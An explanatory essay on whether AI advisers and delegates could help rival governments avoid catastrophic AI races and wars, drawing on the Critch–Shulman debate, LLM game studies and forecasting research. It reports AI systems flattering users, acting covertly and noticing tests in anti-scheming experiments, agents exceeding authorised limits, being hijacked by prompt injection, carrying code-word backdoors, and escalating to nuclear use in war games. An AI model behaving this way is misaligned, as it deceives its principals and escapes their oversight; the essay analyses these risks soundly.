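Others in the 2021 discussion went further and suggested that AI could design the agreements. One asked why an automated chief executive would not propose a joint limit to its board and then to other firms, whose own systems would be reasoning the same way. Another pointed out that people could ask an aligned system that was bad at cooperating to design one that was good at it. Shulman doubted that early technical research on cooperation between AI systems would help much, since aligned systems could do that research once they were smart enough. But he thought the more important coordination problems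 would come earlier, among the people developing the technology.

In a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Shulman used the example of COVID-19 to argue that leaders might listen to AI advisers even though they often ignore human experts. A leader would have grounds to trust an adviser that allies had built or audited. The adviser could identify which office was holding up a vaccine and how the delay would affect the leader's chances of re-election. A local official who reported an outbreak on its advice would be harder to blame for causing a panic. If everyone could see its forecasts, voters would know when a politician had ignored them.

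The pandemic also shows that AI advisers would have to do more than warn governments. Experts had warned for years that a pandemic was likely, and Shulman estimates that it would have been worth spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention, but governments lacked a strong enough reason to act. A public forecast from AI advisers might give them one, but a forecast about a secret military AI project would probably stay secret too, so voters could not punish a president who ignored it.

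### Advice that leaders do not get or do not want

Critch replied that the warnings might have no way to reach the people in charge. In his story, the directors had already cut the meetings where their automated chief executive would have raised the problem. Governments in a fast-moving competition could also cut meetings with their AI advisers, although a warning of imminent death takes much less time than a full review of a company's decisions.

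Leaders also choose their advisers. Shulman noted that people prefer news that flatters their side, though nobody wants a service that openly promises to lie. He worried that an authoritarian government might train AI to strengthen loyalty and end up deluding its own leaders. Still, his best guess was that AI would greatly improve people's understanding of the facts.

Commercial products give some reason to doubt that leaders would have trustworthy AI advisers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering models more. A president can replace an adviser he dislikes, so he may end up with one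 that tells him the AI race is going well.

Even a perfectly honest adviser may recommend something dangerous. In Powell's example of a rising power and a declining one, the declining state's adviser would report that attacking now was the better choice. Honest advice corrects mistakes but does not make the rising state's promises believable. Advisers could help by devising better ways to verify promises. They could also worsen the problem of bluffing, since a system that never lies to its own government may be very good at helping that government deceive another.

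Leaders may also choose to gamble even when they have accurate forecasts. Suppose an adviser correctly reports that standing firm in a crisis carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the leader accepts the risk because the stakes are high. If leaders make the same choice in 20 such crises, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 64%. Shulman concedes that great powers might knowingly take enormous risks, which would include cases like this.

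### The flash war

In Critch's story "Flash War", from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, two countries' weapons-monitoring systems start a war by mistake. Critch accepted that more reliable detectors would make the accident less likely. But the malfunction is deadly only because each country has threatened to annihilate the other and they have no way to calm a crisis. He thought a slower war would give peacemakers more chances to step in.

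Another participant in the discussion tested Shulman's argument by changing the story so that war breaks out without anyone lying or knowingly taking a huge risk. In this version, the AI systems are mostly aligned, and leaders let them make military decisions because they mistakenly believe the systems are very good at it. The systems commit themselves to retaliate at the slightest provocation, tell their leaders about these commitments, and sincerely persuade them that the policy is safe. Then something triggers the threats, and either the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene or the leaders decide that their best hope is to keep trusting the systems.

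Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should be reasonably good at forecasting the danger of doing so. Bargaining might still fail, but on average the failure should not surprise leaders, because their AI would have given them a realistic estimate of the risk.

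The other participant was less sure that leaders could tell a competent system from an incompetent one. Leaders might see AI outperform people in many fields and assume it would also do so in a nuclear crisis, where nobody has much experience. Competition could rush them into using it before they had tested it properly. Governments have also trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders kept the power to override the system, they might be afraid to use that power once fighting had begun.

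Armies may delegate less to AI than the story assumes. Lindsay (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because it operates within stable institutions, while the complexity and uncertainty of war tend to frustrate ambitious military automation. He expects armed forces to use AI mostly in their more orderly activities. This makes complete delegation less likely, but it is less reassuring about missile-warning centres, which are among the more orderly parts of an army.

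Partial delegation carries its own risk. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania warns that commanders short of time may defer to machines, and that human involvement may only delay escalation unless every side has a way to halt it. It compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9% in five minutes, partly because of trading algorithms. Prices recovered soon after an exchange paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, but no institution can pause both armies in a war. In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre asked how anyone would end "a war that's happening at superhuman speeds", and said there was no good answer yet.

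The Cold War offers some support for Shulman's optimism. If each of ten near misses had carried a 50% chance of nuclear war, the chance of escaping all ten would have been about one in a thousand, so something probably held people back. This inference is weaker than it would otherwise be, because only survivors can make it. In 1983, when a warning system reported five American missiles, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that it was a false alarm. A machine with better judgement than Petrov's might have made the world safer, but one that retaliated automatically on the same data would have started a war.

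### When two good bargainers miss a deal

Shulman's argument also assumes that capable AI systems would find terms that both sides could accept if such terms existed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* disputes this. The group, which studies conflict between AI systems, points out that neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted a nuclear war in 1962, yet they came close to one. It argues that even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to reach a deal, because two excellent reasoners can disagree about what makes a deal acceptable.

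Suppose two states have each given an AI delegate the authority to choose between two treaties:

| | Value to state A | Value to state B |
|---|---|---|
| **First treaty** | 8 | 3 |
| **Second treaty** | 5 | 5 |
| **No treaty** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose AI delegates for states A and B are negotiating over two possible treaties. The first creates more total value, and the second divides value equally. A's delegate has learned to insist on the largest total, and B's on equal shares. Each refuses anything else, because rivals could exploit a delegate known to accept any offer. The states therefore get no treaty, though both would have preferred either one to none. Greater intelligence does not settle which principle is right. If the delegates try to agree on a principle first, each will favour the one that gives its own state more, and they will have the same dispute.

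Delegates may also start from different assumptions about each other. Suppose A threatens an attack that would do B 60 units of harm unless B gives up something worth 10 units. B does better to refuse if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is less than one in six. A's delegate expects B to put the chance at one in two, so it commits to attacking if B refuses. But B's delegate was trained against opponents that usually bluffed and puts the chance at one in ten, so B refuses and A attacks. Goldstein describes a related danger in conflicts between people and AI. These conflicts may lack the obvious stopping points, such as borders, that help human enemies limit a war.

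The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks these failures are most likely between AI systems that developers train separately, and compares such systems to people from different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers from Western students usually range from 42% to 48% of the money, while those across 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. A proposer used to offering a quarter could easily offend someone who expected nearly half.

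Shulman's answer to the flash war applies here too. Delegates that were good at forecasting would see that their rules might clash, and could warn their governments before committing themselves. The governments could then choose a treaty by lottery or add a side payment. This works only if the delegates have not already made threats they cannot withdraw, so leaders would be much safer using AI as an adviser than letting it make binding commitments.

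### How language models negotiate and handle crises

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Elif Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested several models in simple two-player games lasting ten rounds each. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, but it never cooperated again after the other player defected once. It did worse in a game like the choice between the two treaties, where both players gain by choosing the same option but each gains more from a different one. People often take turns in such games, but GPT-4 kept choosing the option that favoured it. It improved when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may not share this weakness.

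Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when they did badly as a result. Anthropic's model was the most forgiving. These results support the claim that separately trained systems play the same game differently, although developers could presumably change how their systems play.

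Models have had more success at ordinary bargaining. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant ones were good at winning a larger share. Some competitors used prompt injection, sending text that takes control of the other side's model. A government could not safely rely on a delegate that an opponent could hijack, however loyal it was in normal use.

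The closest test of the flash war is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts sped up when each side found the other's threats credible. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave way or withdrew.

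No lives were at stake in these games, and the models may have treated them as contests to win. Payne did not have people play the same games. In a different war game, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts and found that the two often agreed, but that the models could be more aggressive. Payne's models also acted as leaders, not advisers, and nobody asked them how likely a catastrophe was. His results are a good reason not to let such models make the decisions in a crisis, but they do not show that the same models would give a president bad advice.

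### How far leaders could trust current systems

Shulman's advisers would have to be good at forecasting and honest about what they expected. The Forecasting Research Institute tests forecasting skill with ForecastBench, a set of questions about events that have not yet happened. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the result. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

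A good average score on forecasting questions would not prove that a model could forecast a rare disaster. Suppose an arms race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and an adviser puts it at 1%. The error raises the adviser's expected Brier score on that question by only 0.0081 (the square of 0.09). Averaged over several hundred questions, the difference would be too small to notice, but a leader who would stop racing if told the risk was 10% might continue if told it was 1%.

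Even with more practice, AI advisers may not learn to predict reliably how a race to superintelligence would go. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman explained that an AI can learn from predictions about the lives of a million workers because what happens to one is largely independent of what happens to another. Wars and financial crises, however, affect everyone at once, and there is only one history to learn from. He proposed testing whether a model trained only on old data could predict later events, but no past event closely resembles a race to superintelligence.

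Evidence on the honesty of AI models is mixed. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which measured how often models acted covertly, for example by withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task, in situations designed to tempt them. Extra training reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the training also made the models more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which accounted for part of the improvement. A leader needs to know how an adviser behaves when it does not think it is being tested.

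More capable models still have this problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and two months later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. An adviser that only writes reports has fewer chances to exceed its authority than an agent with access to computers, but developers who cannot yet keep agents within their instructions are some way from proving to a government that an adviser is loyal.

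### What the stated odds cover

Critch's estimate of at least 10% covers only human extinction this century caused by races between cultures, not lesser disasters. It does not assume that alignment succeeds. Critch said his estimate had fallen considerably over about three years because researchers had begun to discuss such dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

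Critch asked Shulman for his own percentage, but Shulman did not give one. He said that reasonably effective alignment would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk". He also saw a substantial possibility that misaligned systems from more than one company or country would take over together.

The two statements are compatible. Suppose alignment has a 30% chance of failing, and that a race ends in extinction 30% of the time if alignment fails and 2% of the time if it succeeds. The overall chance of extinction is then 9% + 1.4%, or about 10%, as Critch said. Guaranteeing alignment would cut that to 2%, removing about four-fifths of the risk, as Shulman said. But if the chance of extinction were 10% whether or not alignment succeeded, Shulman's claim would be wrong even though Critch's figure was right. Neither of them stated the chance of extinction given successful alignment, which would settle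 their disagreement.

### Whether the advice would come in time

Shulman expects trust between rivals to be fairly easy once the technology is mature. Each government could train its own adviser by well-understood methods and check whether its answers matched the others', much as scientists of different religions agree on the age of the dinosaurs. He thinks the "really hard cases" come early, when one country or company is well ahead. A government that is behind cannot build an equally good system to check the answers of the leader's AI. The leader could share a copy of its AI, but doing so might give away its advantage in the talks.

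The government that received a copy would also have to worry about backdoors, hidden features that change a system's behaviour in response to a secret signal. An AI model could behave perfectly in every test, then start working against that government when it received a code word. Shulman compared this to Russia or China buying Microsoft Windows. Their experts can look for weaknesses but cannot be sure of finding them all. He urged governments to fund research on detecting backdoors. They need this research anyway to be sure that their own contractors' systems are loyal to them.

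Despite these difficulties, Shulman is not persuaded that companies should pause early. He thinks a pause will be far more useful when AI can automate most AI research, because having six months instead of two to make such a system safe could decide the outcome. By then, clear evidence of what AI could do would also make governments more willing to act. An earlier voluntary pause might prevent a later one. He sees a stronger case for binding international controls close to that point.

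One reason to agree sooner, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, is that today's developers do not know which rules for bargaining between AI systems would favour them, so they have less to argue about. Better-informed successors could work out which rule favoured them most and hold out for it. In the Center's simple model, waiting is also risky in a close race, because each developer may settle on a design before seeing its rival's. Developers could agree early to test their systems against one another, or to build one system jointly.

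Governments could do some of this work without pausing AI development. They could forbid AI delegates from making threats that no human can withdraw, and they could start building ways to verify an agreement, since much of that will take years. Otherwise, if AI advisers become good enough to convince governments only six months before the danger arrives, two frightened governments may agree on a limit that neither can check.
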